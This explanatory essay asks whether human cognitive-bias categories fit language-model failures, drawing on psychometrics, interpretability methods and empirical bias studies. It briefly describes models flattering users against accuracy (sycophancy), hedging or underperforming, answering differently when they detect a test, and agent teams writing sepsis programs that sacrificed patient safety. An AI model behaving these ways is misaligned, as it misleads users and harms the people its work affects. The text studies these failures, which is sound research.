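# Whether human cognitive-bias categories fit the failures of language models

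## What it means for a bias label to name a mechanism

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated norm, such as logic, probability theory or the known answer. Psychologists have described many in people, including overconfidence and anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their next estimate towards it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also make recurring errors, and researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary for these failures from human psychology. They write that a model is overconfident, avoids a question, anchors, or is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters a user even when doing so makes its answer less accurate. Such a label may name a mechanism inside the model that produces the failures, or it may only group outputs that look alike.

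Suppose a user says they think a minor treaty dates from 1874 and asks the model to confirm it. The model replies that the year is definitely 1874, but the correct year is 1878. One reader will call this overconfidence, because the model expressed a certainty it had no basis for. Another will call it a failure to abstain, because a model without reliable information about the treaty should have declined to answer. A third will object that the model simply yielded to the user.

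Each description fits the reply, but they imply different ways of preventing it. If the model yielded to the user's guess, asking the same question without the guess should produce a different answer. If the model is too certain in general, removing the guess may change the year but will leave the "definitely" in place. If the model failed to abstain, its internal state may already have carried some sign that the treaty was unfamiliar, but that sign didn't lead it to answer "I don't know". So for explaining or repairing the error, a label is right when it names a mechanism, meaning the parts of the model's computation that produce a behaviour, such that changing them changes the behaviour. More than one label could be right, since two mechanisms could have combined to produce the treaty answer, and none would be right if the answer came from a mechanism that no human bias term describes.

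### Joints and kinds

Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind if it follows divisions that exist in nature, or what Harold Fowler's 1914 translation of Plato's *Phaedrus* calls "the natural joints". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives gold as an example. Gold's atomic structure accounts for its colour and malleability, so anyone who identifies a lump as gold can infer a good deal else about it. The class of round green things supports no such inferences because, as Khalidi (2024) points out in *Natural Kinds*, it includes Granny Smith apples and some tennis balls, which share nothing further. Jade looks like one mineral, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) calls it a failed kind because the name covers two distinct minerals. A bias label could likewise cover errors that share one mechanism, as with gold, or errors that look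 alike but have different mechanisms, as with jade, and closer study of their surface features will not settle which.

Khalidi lists cognitive biases among the categories whose status as kinds is open, and notes that a broad category may not be a kind even when narrower ones within it are. For example, "memory" may not be a kind even if memory for events and memory for facts each are. In an earlier chapter in *Cognitive Heuristics and Biases* (Khalidi 2023), Khalidi and Joshua Mugg conclude that "cognitive bias" as a whole is too mixed to be a real cognitive kind, but that the tendency to give one's own opinions more weight than contrary ones is a better candidate. We therefore have to ask separately whether each bias label names a kind.

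A label can also be useful without naming a mechanism. Predators and knives are functional kinds, meaning that their members share what they do and little else. A knife can be made of chipped stone, glass or steel. "Overconfident" might be a label of this kind. If so, it would still help users know what to watch for, but there would be no reason to expect one treatment to work on every instance.

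### From a label to a measurement

Psychologists met this problem in testing. They can't observe anxiety-proneness directly, so they infer it from several measurements, and they call such an attribute a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is named after. In the classic paper on the subject, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but calling X a test of anxiety-proneness leaves room for other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness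 and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. These further results would make the ambition explanation hard to defend.

The same doubt applies to tests of models. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a sycophancy test should not merely measure politeness, and that a test of calibration (the match between stated confidence and accuracy) should not merely measure verbosity. Defining sycophancy as whatever the sycophancy test measures doesn't solve the problem, because then the test could never fail to measure sycophancy. The construct needs properties that show up outside the test. This is why Khalidi regards the search for valid constructs and the search for natural kinds as one enterprise.

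Different measures of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more than measures of different constructs do (discriminant validity). Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, insisted on checking both together because every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it. Respondents react to a question's form as well as its content, and a single score mixes the two reactions. To separate them, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulate all the correlations.

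Here is an invented case. Researchers give 50 models two multiple-choice tests. In one, each model picks from a list how sure it is of its answers, and the researchers compare its choices with its accuracy to get an overconfidence score. In the other, they count how often it picks "cannot answer", a measure of avoidance. They then collect open-ended replies from the same models, in which human raters count firm claims that turn out false (overconfidence) and sentences that sidestep the question (avoidance). The correlations across the 50 models come out like this:

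| | Overconfidence, multiple choice | Avoidance, multiple choice | Overconfidence, open reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance, multiple choice | .60 | | |
| Overconfidence, open reply | .15 | .05 | |
| Avoidance, open reply | .05 | .15 | .60 |

The two overconfidence scores, which come from tests in different formats, correlate at .15, and so do the two avoidance scores. With 50 models, chance alone would produce a correlation that large about three times in ten. Overconfidence and avoidance scores correlate at .60 when the tests share a format. Tests with the same format therefore share 36 per cent of their variance (the square of the correlation), while tests with the same name share about 2 per cent. This may be because a model that favours last options scores high on both tests if "completely sure" and "cannot answer" both come last in their lists. In open formats, longer replies may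 contain both more false claims and more evasions. The scores reflect the test format rather than the biases they are named after. For the labels to be justified, tests with the same name would have to correlate at about .60, and tests that share only a format at about .15.

Real tables can look this bad. Campbell and Fiske reprinted 1934 data on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, each measured by peer ratings and by a word-association test. Correlations between the two measures of the same trait ranged from .10 to .16, while correlations between different traits rated by peers ranged from .63 to .78. In another of their examples, attitudes to one's father and to one's boss correlated .64 when both were measured by interview, which on its own might have seemed to be evidence of a general attitude to authority. But attitude to the boss as measured by interview correlated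 −.10 with the same attitude as measured by a checklist.

Language models seem especially prone to favouring one end of a rating scale regardless of what an item says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire that mixes items such as "I worry about things" with opposites such as "I keep my cool". A trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, whereas a habit of choosing high numbers pushes both up. Depending on the trait, the two sets of answers correlated between −.69 and −.82 among 20,993 people, but between +.61 and +.81 among the models. The researchers estimate that favouring one end of the scale accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. Five of the models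 gave the same number to every item. The proprietary models, the most capable in the set, still showed the habit, but less strongly.

Those percentages come from personality questionnaires, where items such as "I worry about things" have no correct answer. A test of overconfidence can check a model against known answers, so the share due to format may well be smaller. But nobody can assume it is small without comparing results from a second method.

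### One factor behind several scores

When several tests do agree, the simplest explanation is that one unobserved variable lies behind them all. Psychologists write this as

score = loading × factor + error

where the factor is the unobserved variable and the loading expresses how strongly a given test depends on it. Put every score and the factor on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and assume that the errors are unrelated to the factor and to each other. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of .9 and .8 should correlate at .9 × .8 = .72, and the factor accounts for 81 per cent of the variance in one and 64 per cent in the other.

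Four tests are enough to check this model, because they give six correlations to fit with only four loadings. Two tests give a single correlation, which some pair of loadings will always fit. If one factor explains all six correlations, then splitting the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the correlations within each pair gives the same product for every split. In the invented table the products are .60 × .60 = .36, .15 × .15 = .0225 and .05 × .05 = .0025, so no single factor could produce these correlations. Two weakly related factors, one for each format, would come close.

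Factor analysis reverses this reasoning by starting from the correlations among many scores and looking for a few unobserved variables that would explain them. Sometimes it finds a general factor, a single variable on which nearly all the scores depend. Researchers still have to interpret and name each factor themselves. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that factors drawn from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size.

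Giving a model a test written for people also assumes measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to its construct in the same way in both populations. A person and a model with the same true level of a trait would then have the same chances of each score. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, checked one questionnaire item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Its loading on open-mindedness was .60 in a sample of 470 people and .25 in 100 runs of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The factor therefore accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in people's answers and about 6 per cent in the model's. The comparison treats repeated runs of one model as a population of respondents, which Sühr and colleagues admit is disputable. It still shows how a test can return ordinary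 scores when the link between score and trait is weak.

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives one reason to expect such breaks in invariance. Test items, or close paraphrases of them, may be in a model's training data, so that the model recognises an item where a person would have to respond to its content. Textbook anchoring problems are obvious candidates. But human tests often fail strict invariance too. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in models, points out that the human index it builds on fails this requirement across countries, and that some researchers think the requirement is too strict for comparisons anyway. A failure of invariance is a good reason not to compare a model's score with a person's, but the test may still measure some construct specific to models.

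### Reaching inside the model

Scores and correlations don't establish causes. Sühr and colleagues prefer a stricter definition of validity, proposed by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his co-workers, under which a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Psychologists can seldom show this for people, but researchers can change a language model's parameters, training data or prompt, measure the effect on its scores, and start again without the model retaining anything from the previous attempt.

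Researchers can also alter a model's computation while it runs. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A stack of layers updates these lists, with each layer mixing in information from other tokens. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. Researchers call the numbers in the intermediate lists activations. Anyone with the hardware can record or change the activations of an open-weight model, which is a model whose developer has published its parameters.

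A model's activations can be written as a list of numbers. A list of 4,000 numbers marks a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. A direction in that space is a vector along which some property or behaviour varies. One common way to find a direction for, say, unwarranted certainty is to collect activations from a few hundred replies that show it and a few hundred that do not, average each group, and subtract one average from the other.

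A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the model's activations. It usually multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. If a probe can distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones on new questions, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Researchers can go further by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtracting it, to see what changes. If subtracting the certainty direction turns "definitely" into "probably", the direction has some causal effect on the wording, at least at the strengths tried. Other researchers look for a circuit, a small set of model components and connections that accounts for most of the causal effect on a behaviour. They might run the treaty question with and without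 the user's guess, copy one component's activations from one run into the other, and check whether the year in the answer changes. Repeating this for every component shows which ones affect the answer.

The last tool is a pattern of results from the study of brain injuries. After surgery on his medial temporal lobes, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events, but he could still learn new motor skills. That suggests two kinds of memory, though perhaps memory for facts is just more fragile, and any damage affects it first. A patient with the opposite pattern rules this out. Psychologists call the pair of findings a double dissociation, evidence that each of two abilities or behaviours can change while the other stays intact. Showing this in a model would take one intervention that lowers overconfidence without changing avoidance, and another that does the reverse.

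### Four tests of a label

A claim that a bias label names a mechanism in language models can now face four tests.

1. Cases under one label go together. Models that are overconfident about history should tend to be overconfident about chemistry, and in open replies as well as in multiple choice, by more than a shared format would produce.
2. Cases under different labels come apart. If every measure of overconfidence rises and falls with every measure of avoidance, there are two names and one thing, or two names and one test format.
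3. An intervention changes all the cases under the label and only those. Steering against overconfidence should lower it in stated percentages and in wording, across subjects, without shifting how often the model refuses requests or how much it knows.
4. The same boundaries recur in other models. The vectors themselves need not match, because the number in position 700 of one model's list has no counterpart in another's. The grouping of cases should.

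Jade would pass the first test if it were applied carelessly, because all jade looks much the same. It would fail the third, because a reagent that attacks one of the two minerals called jade won't necessarily affect the other.

The phrase "all and only" has to be read somewhat loosely. Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that convention always plays some part in deciding which mechanisms define a kind. In a language model, every prompt has its own mechanism at the finest level of detail, because each produces its own pattern of activations, while at the coarsest level the whole network is the mechanism behind every answer. A researcher who chooses the level after seeing the results can find one mechanism or many, so the level has to be chosen beforehand. Whether a label names a mechanism will usually be a matter of degree.

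### Overconfidence, avoidance and reactivity

The tests need definitions that classify outputs without assuming what caused them. Overconfidence is expressing or acting on more certainty than the model's accuracy warrants. A model that claims to be 90 per cent sure of each answer in a set of questions but gets only 60 per cent right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The definition includes actions because a model can delete a file or submit a form based on a guess, without stating a percentage.

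Avoidance is refusing, abstaining, hedging or underperforming instead of giving a direct answer or full effort. A model refuses when it declines a request because of what it asks for, such as instructions for a weapon, and abstains when it declines to answer because the answer is unknown or the question is unclear. Both can produce the same sentence, "I can't help with that", so the grouping needs testing. Avoidance is not always a fault, since the complaint in the treaty case was that the model avoided too little.

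Reactivity is changing an answer because of something that should not affect it, such as an anchor, pressure from a user or signs of being tested. The treaty reply counts as reactive only if the model would have answered differently without the user's guess. This is the least secure of the terms here because it has no settled meaning for models. Psychologists mostly use it for people who behave differently because someone is observing or measuring them, and only the signs of being tested fit that use. It can also be unclear what should not affect an answer. A stray number in a prompt is no evidence about the length of a river, but a user who objects that they have the treaty in front of them and it says 1878 has supplied evidence, and a model should change its answer in response.

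## The case that human bias categories fit language models

The argument for using human bias terms starts with the fact that language models learn from people. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. If the estimates in that text tend to follow whatever number the writer had just seen, the model has to reproduce that tendency to predict the text well. Developers then train the model to be an assistant, using answers that people wrote and people's ratings of its replies, which can also introduce human biases. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* that human biases probably enter models through both phases.

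Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) make a stronger case in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, arguing that models have acquired "the many biases of the species that created them", often in exaggerated form. They say models have even acquired the gap between what people profess and how they judge. Several widely used models described African Americans positively when asked directly. But when the same content was presented in African American English and in Standard American English, the models were more likely to assign the speaker of African American English to a low-status job and to convict them of a crime.

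Human categories fit only if models inherit the boundaries between biases as well as the errors. A defender can argue that human text contains distinct errors that occur in different circumstances, such as estimates pulled toward a number mentioned beforehand, overconfident forecasts, and choices that depend on wording. To predict the right error, a model has to tell those circumstances apart. But a single, cruder tendency might produce much of the same behavior. A model that gave too much weight to whatever its prompt mentioned would follow anchors, respond to wording and yield to users.

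### Testing models like experimental subjects

Early results looked much as the inheritance argument predicts. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave 12 short problems from psychology to OpenAI's GPT-3. One of them describes Linda, who is outspoken, bright and politically active, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. The second option can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but people tend to choose it and so did GPT-3. It solved six of the problems and made a typical human mistake on the other six.

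Binz and Schulz counted all 12 of GPT-3's answers as human-like, but a model that solved every problem would have had the same count. GPT-3's mistakes are better evidence, and they only partly matched the mistakes people make. It avoided a well-known error about taxis, in which people ignore how common each colour of cab is. When choosing between gambles, it showed three of the six biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who founded this line of research, had found in people.

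Unlike the Linda problem, many judgements have no provably wrong option, so a researcher can detect a bias in them only by asking the same question twice with one thing changed. In one anchoring test by Malberg and colleagues, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company allocating a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. It picks a percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The second version is identical except that it first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 per cent. The model gets the two versions separately, so the 87 can't affect its answer to the first.

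Suppose the model picks 30 per cent without the anchor and 60 per cent with it. Most of the tests divide the difference between the two answers by the larger one, which here gives (60 − 30) / 60 = 0.5. The score is positive if the answer moved in the direction in which the bias is expected to move people's answers. A move from 10 to 20 per cent would also score 0.5, because the score measures relative change and gives little indication of how much money the anchor moved.

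The 87 may also be a reasonable hint. The question gives no source for the number, and a new employee who heard it from a colleague might take it as a sign of what the company usually spends. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) addresses this problem by presenting the same numbers once as the output of a random generator and once as coming from a reliable source.

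Malberg and colleagues wrote one pair of templates for each of 30 biases. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, filled in the details for 200 management scenarios, five times each, which made 30,000 tests. The researchers ran the tests on 20 models with between 1 billion and more than 175 billion parameters. Most of the average scores were positive. Anchoring averaged 0.39 and was positive in 19 of the 20 models. The framing effect, in which different wordings of the same facts lead to different choices, averaged 0.41. Two biases were strongly reversed: status-quo bias, where the models preferred change, and the disposition effect, which is investors' tendency to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it.

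This is good evidence that models often err in the direction people do, but weaker evidence that human bias categories fit them. The 1,000 anchoring tests vary the industry and the job but keep the same question around the number, so their results may agree because the tests share a format, a problem Campbell and Fiske warned about. Malberg and colleagues also took the 30 biases from a published chart of 188 human ones, which they ranked by how often management research mentions them. A benchmark built this way can show that a model lacks a human bias or has the opposite one, but it can't show that the model's errors fall into groups nobody has named in people.

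For *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates for eight biases. They let 45 models reply in their own words and used software to extract an answer from each of 2.8 million responses. Average rates of bias-consistent answers ranged from 17.8 to 57.3 per cent, and larger models tended to have lower rates.

Those rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. In one example, you enter a room, people start laughing, and you have to decide whether this is good, bad or neither. "Good" and "bad" both count as biased, so a model that answered at random would look biased two-thirds of the time. The scenarios also lack matched versions without the biasing element. In another example, the model reads that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates and must estimate the state's population. An answer in the hundreds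 of thousands counts as anchoring, even if the model would have given it without the number.

Adding detail to the prompt reduced availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, by up to 14.9 per cent. It increased overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by character and neglect circumstances, by up to 8.8 per cent. Because the same change moved the two biases in opposite directions, their labels probably mark some real difference, although that difference may lie in the scenarios rather than in the models.

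### Where a model's biases come from

If models inherit their biases from human text, a model's bias profile should depend mainly on its pretraining. But earlier work had found that some biases were stronger after instruction tuning, in which a pretrained model learns from example requests and answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separated the effects of the two phases by swapping instruction datasets between models.

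Itzhak and colleagues used two open models, T5-11B and OLMo-7B, whose developers had each tuned a version on an instruction dataset. T5's is Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks with single answers. OLMo's is Tulu-2, which consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. Itzhak and colleagues trained each pretrained model on its own dataset and on the other's. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, because the order of the examples and the random starting values can shift bias scores. They then tested each of the 12 resulting models for 32 biases, using tests that came from Malberg and colleagues for 30 of them. If bias profiles come from instruction data, models trained on the same dataset should resemble each other, whereas if the profiles come from pretraining, models that share a pretrained model should.

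The researchers compared the two groupings with several measures. One is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when members of a group are much closer to each other than to outsiders. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction dataset 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that outside developers had tuned on two shared datasets. Pretraining therefore seems to matter more than instruction data. But 0.104 is close to zero, so the profiles overlap a good deal. T5 and OLMo also differ in size and architecture, and the swap can't separate the effects of those from the effect of the text.

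The scores before and after tuning complicate the inheritance argument. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, not whether it follows. For logically valid arguments, neither pretrained model showed much of it. After training on its usual instruction data, T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. When the models were tuned on each other's data, most T5 models still had positive scores and most OLMo models negative ones. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining creates a latent bias that tuning brings out. Yet both models learned from human text and ended up with opposite biases, so learning from such text evidently doesn't guarantee the human bias.

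One reason may be that models copy reports of behaviour without working out what the behaviour shows. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and added that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That preference doesn't show that people like Tenits more, because 12 Tenits are worth more than 11 Tanas. The models still favoured the currency that people had chosen.

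In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih had the models read abstracts of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. One abstract reported that losses had on average 1.96 times the weight of gains, and another reported 1.07 times. The models showed more loss aversion in their own choices when the abstract reported a stronger effect, even though the text described it as a bias. These abstracts were in the prompt, and reading similar text in training may have a different effect. If the effect is the same, some models may be loss-averse because they were trained on text about loss aversion. Their biases would then match the categories psychologists have published, whether or not those categories fit people.

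Other biases have no obvious source in human writing. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite a preference for model-written text over human-written text, and biases towards invented social groups that no training text could mention. They use these cases to argue that cleaning up the training data won't be enough. The same cases suggest that a list of human biases won't cover every way models fail.

### A human label that led to a remedy

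If a label from psychology describes the cause of a failure, it should also suggest a remedy. Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" when each bystander at an emergency does less because others are present. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in teams of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

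In the main task, either one agent or a team of nine had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs $1,445 per patient on average. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to prioritize. In a team, one manager split the work among eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

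Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. To find out why, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all five models, the gap was 24 points. It fell to 4 points, a drop of 84 per cent, once the researchers controlled for these three behaviours.

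The obvious remedy for diffuse responsibility is to make one agent responsible. When the manager put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, the share of cases caught rose by 26 points, enough to close the average gap. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible didn't reliably work, and neither did having agents review each other's code. The most dependable remedy combined the safety lead with a document setting out the manager's safety requirements. The document alone raised the share by 15 points, but almost none of that gain came through testing, noticing or fixing. It seems to have made the coders more cautious, which is a different mechanism from the one that "diffuse responsibility" describes.

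A human label can be a good guide to a remedy even when its explanation of the cause is less certain, as it is here. Most of the drop in the gap, from 17 points to 4, came when the researchers took account of attempts to fix the program, and a successful attempt is nearly the same thing as the outcome. The coders may also have kept to the parts the manager gave them, which Srinivasan and colleagues accept can be sensible instruction-following. An agent working alone might do the same if its instructions covered only one part. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap in only one model, Opus 4.7.

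### Old puzzles and newer models

As Lin warned, models may recognise classic test items from their training data. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) call this data contamination in *Large language model psychometrics*. Binz and Schulz worried about this in their own results and made small changes to their problems. One puzzle shows four cards, A, K, 4 and 7, and asks which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, although most people choose A and 4. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 chose A and K, which is neither the right answer nor the usual human mistake.

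Contamination can't explain all the early results, however. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski wrote 150 new puzzles with tempting wrong answers for *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023). For example, if a colony of bats that doubles daily fills a cave in 60 days, when is the cave half full? The tempting answer is 30 days and the correct one is 59. One of the largest GPT-3 models gave the tempting answer to 80 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 55 per cent for people. The smallest models mostly failed in other ways. The large model wasn't just repeating answers to famous questions, though it may have memorised their patterns, since the new puzzles follow the same few.

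Later models stopped giving the tempting wrong answers to these puzzles. ChatGPT-4 gave none of them and got 96 per cent of the puzzles right, while people got 38 per cent. When Hagendorff and colleagues told it to answer without showing any reasoning, it still got 88 per cent right. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, likewise found that the models available in 2026 no longer made the mistakes on classic tests that earlier researchers had reported.

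Disguising the problems brought some errors back. Avena and colleagues tested eight pairs of models, with one model in each pair reasoning in writing before answering. The models were nearly perfect on well-known paradoxes, but their performance fell by more than 20 per cent on average when new stories disguised the paradoxes. They averaged 59 per cent on 20 counterintuitive probability problems and 96 per cent on 50 textbook exercises. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84 per cent on the counterintuitive problems.

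One of the disguised problems shows why a wrong answer need not reflect a human bias. In the original Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it, and the contestant should then switch. In the disguised version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He looks at the doors the contestant didn't pick, opens one at random from those that hide a sheep, and reveals the sheep the contestant doesn't want.

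If the contestant picked the special sheep, the host was certain to show the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the car, the chance of that was one half, and if the contestant picked the ordinary sheep, it was zero. The contestant's door therefore hides the special sheep with probability 1 / (1 + ½) = 2/3, so staying is right. Several models answered "switch". People who meet the original problem typically think that switching makes no difference, and the models repeated the published correction of that mistake in a case where it doesn't apply.

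Newer models also keep some biases and reverse others. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave 30 of Malberg and colleagues' items to seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Anchoring shifted all seven models' answers in the same direction as people's, by an average of 16 per cent of the answer scale. Framing shifted all seven in the opposite direction to people's, by 34 per cent of the scale, whereas Malberg and colleagues had found a human-like framing effect in older models. Confirmation bias, loss aversion and persisting with a failing commitment were also reversed in every model, but each bias was tested with only five items, so these three reversals could be due to the choice of items. Differences in sampling and scoring may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier results.

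Kraishan found no bias that reliably shrank as models reasoned for longer. Other evidence on anchoring is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites two studies in which reasoning models were less susceptible to anchors, and another in which the effect persisted in stronger GPT models. Anchoring is still the best candidate among Kraishan's six for a bias that models share with people. The case for framing is weaker. The newer models do respond to wording that shouldn't matter, but when a model favours the opposite wording from people, the cause of the human bias can't be working in the same way in the model.

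### Matching answers and matching causes

Even if a model's answers matched people's perfectly, the match would not show what caused them. Lin calls one version of this problem mechanistic substitution, in which a model answers by predicting tokens but the interpretation of the test assumes some other process. For example, a model may agree that it feels anxious in social situations because those words often occur together. Lin also describes an experiment in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had shown, although the dilemmas were the same. This reversal would be unexpected if the original answers reflected a moral outlook.

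*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* tested seven models on 12 tasks, most of them from Kahneman and Tversky's work, and repeated each task ten times. According to Avena and colleagues' summary of the results, many errors were of kinds that people don't typically make, such as sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer. Someone scoring the answers only as right or wrong would have counted these errors as signs of the human bias being tested.

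Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by using "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without claiming that a psychological state underlies it. They therefore give up the stronger claim that the label names a mechanism.

A defender of the stronger claim can reply to Lin that predicting the next token is the task a model performs, and many different computations could perform it. One might handle anchors and wording separately, much as the human categories suggest, while another might use a single mechanism that overweights whatever the prompt mentions. Both could give the same answers on all the tests described so far. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as correlations among bias scores across models, or experiments like CogBias, which tests whether each bias has a separate direction in a model's activations.

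## The case for categories drawn from the models, and for labels as search tools only

Researchers who doubt that human bias terms name mechanisms in language models can replace the terms with categories based on how developers build and train models. Or they can keep the terms as aids to finding failures, without assuming that failures with the same label share a cause.

### Predicting errors from training

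In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue for replacing human bias categories with ones drawn from the models. They start from the task a model is trained to do, much as biologists start from the problems an animal has to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, store thousands of seeds each year and have to find them months later. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds. A language model is trained mainly to predict the next word in internet text, a task known as autoregression. McCoy and colleagues expected this training to affect the model's behavior even on quite different tasks, such as arithmetic.

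They predicted that a model would do worse at a task that is rare in its training text than at a common task of equal complexity, and worse when the right answer is an improbable string of words. They also expected improbable inputs to cause errors, but less often. The tasks they chose have a single right answer, so probability should make no difference.

One task is to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People use rot-13 on internet forums to hide spoilers, so it is about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models in the study, were much better at decoding rot-13 than a shift of 2, although both are equally easy to undo.

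McCoy and colleagues then kept the cipher the same and varied the message. They used ordinary sentences from a news site, the same sentences with unlikely words swapped in, and those altered sentences with their words shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences but only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. In one message with swapped words, it changed the unlikely name "Annathon" to "Annabeth".

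Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. The probability of a message given its coded form is proportional to

P(coded form | message) × P(message)

For a perfect decoder, the first term is zero for every message except the right one, so how common a message is makes no difference. But a trained network's estimates are imperfect. Suppose a model puts the first term at 0.9 for "Annathon" and 0.05 for "Annabeth", and "Annabeth" is 100 times as probable in ordinary text. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 5, so the wrong name comes out more than five times as probable as the right one.

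In rot-13, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because the alphabet has 26 letters and shifting by 13 twice returns each letter to where it started. Yet GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences and correctly encoded only 21 per cent. Decoding turns gibberish into English and encoding does the reverse, so the probability of the output seems to matter more than that of the input.

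Language models recall facts less reliably when those facts appear rarely in their training text. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99 per cent of the public figures mentioned most often online, but for only 23 per cent of those mentioned least. It said the cyclist Jacques Hanegraaf was born on 16 November 1960, when the correct date is 14 December 1960. Giving the wrong date for a minor treaty would be the same sort of error. Calling it overconfidence describes the tone of the reply, whereas the treaty's rarity in training text helps predict that the date will be wrong.

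This is the main advantage of model-based categories. No list of human biases includes misreading a cipher because the message is improbable, so nobody working from such a list would think to test for it. An ordinary decoding test would not reveal the problem either, because improbable sentences are by definition rare in the text testers draw their examples from. Output probability may also explain some errors that look unrelated, such as the answer "switch" to the disguised Monty Hall problem.

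McCoy and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty of 15 questions right after it had answered them wrongly. It gave all of them a 1 on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4 may have been repeating what people write about computers in general, since in one case it wrote that the task was straightforward for a computer program. The same ratings from a person would look like overconfidence.

### Do reasoning models still show the pattern?

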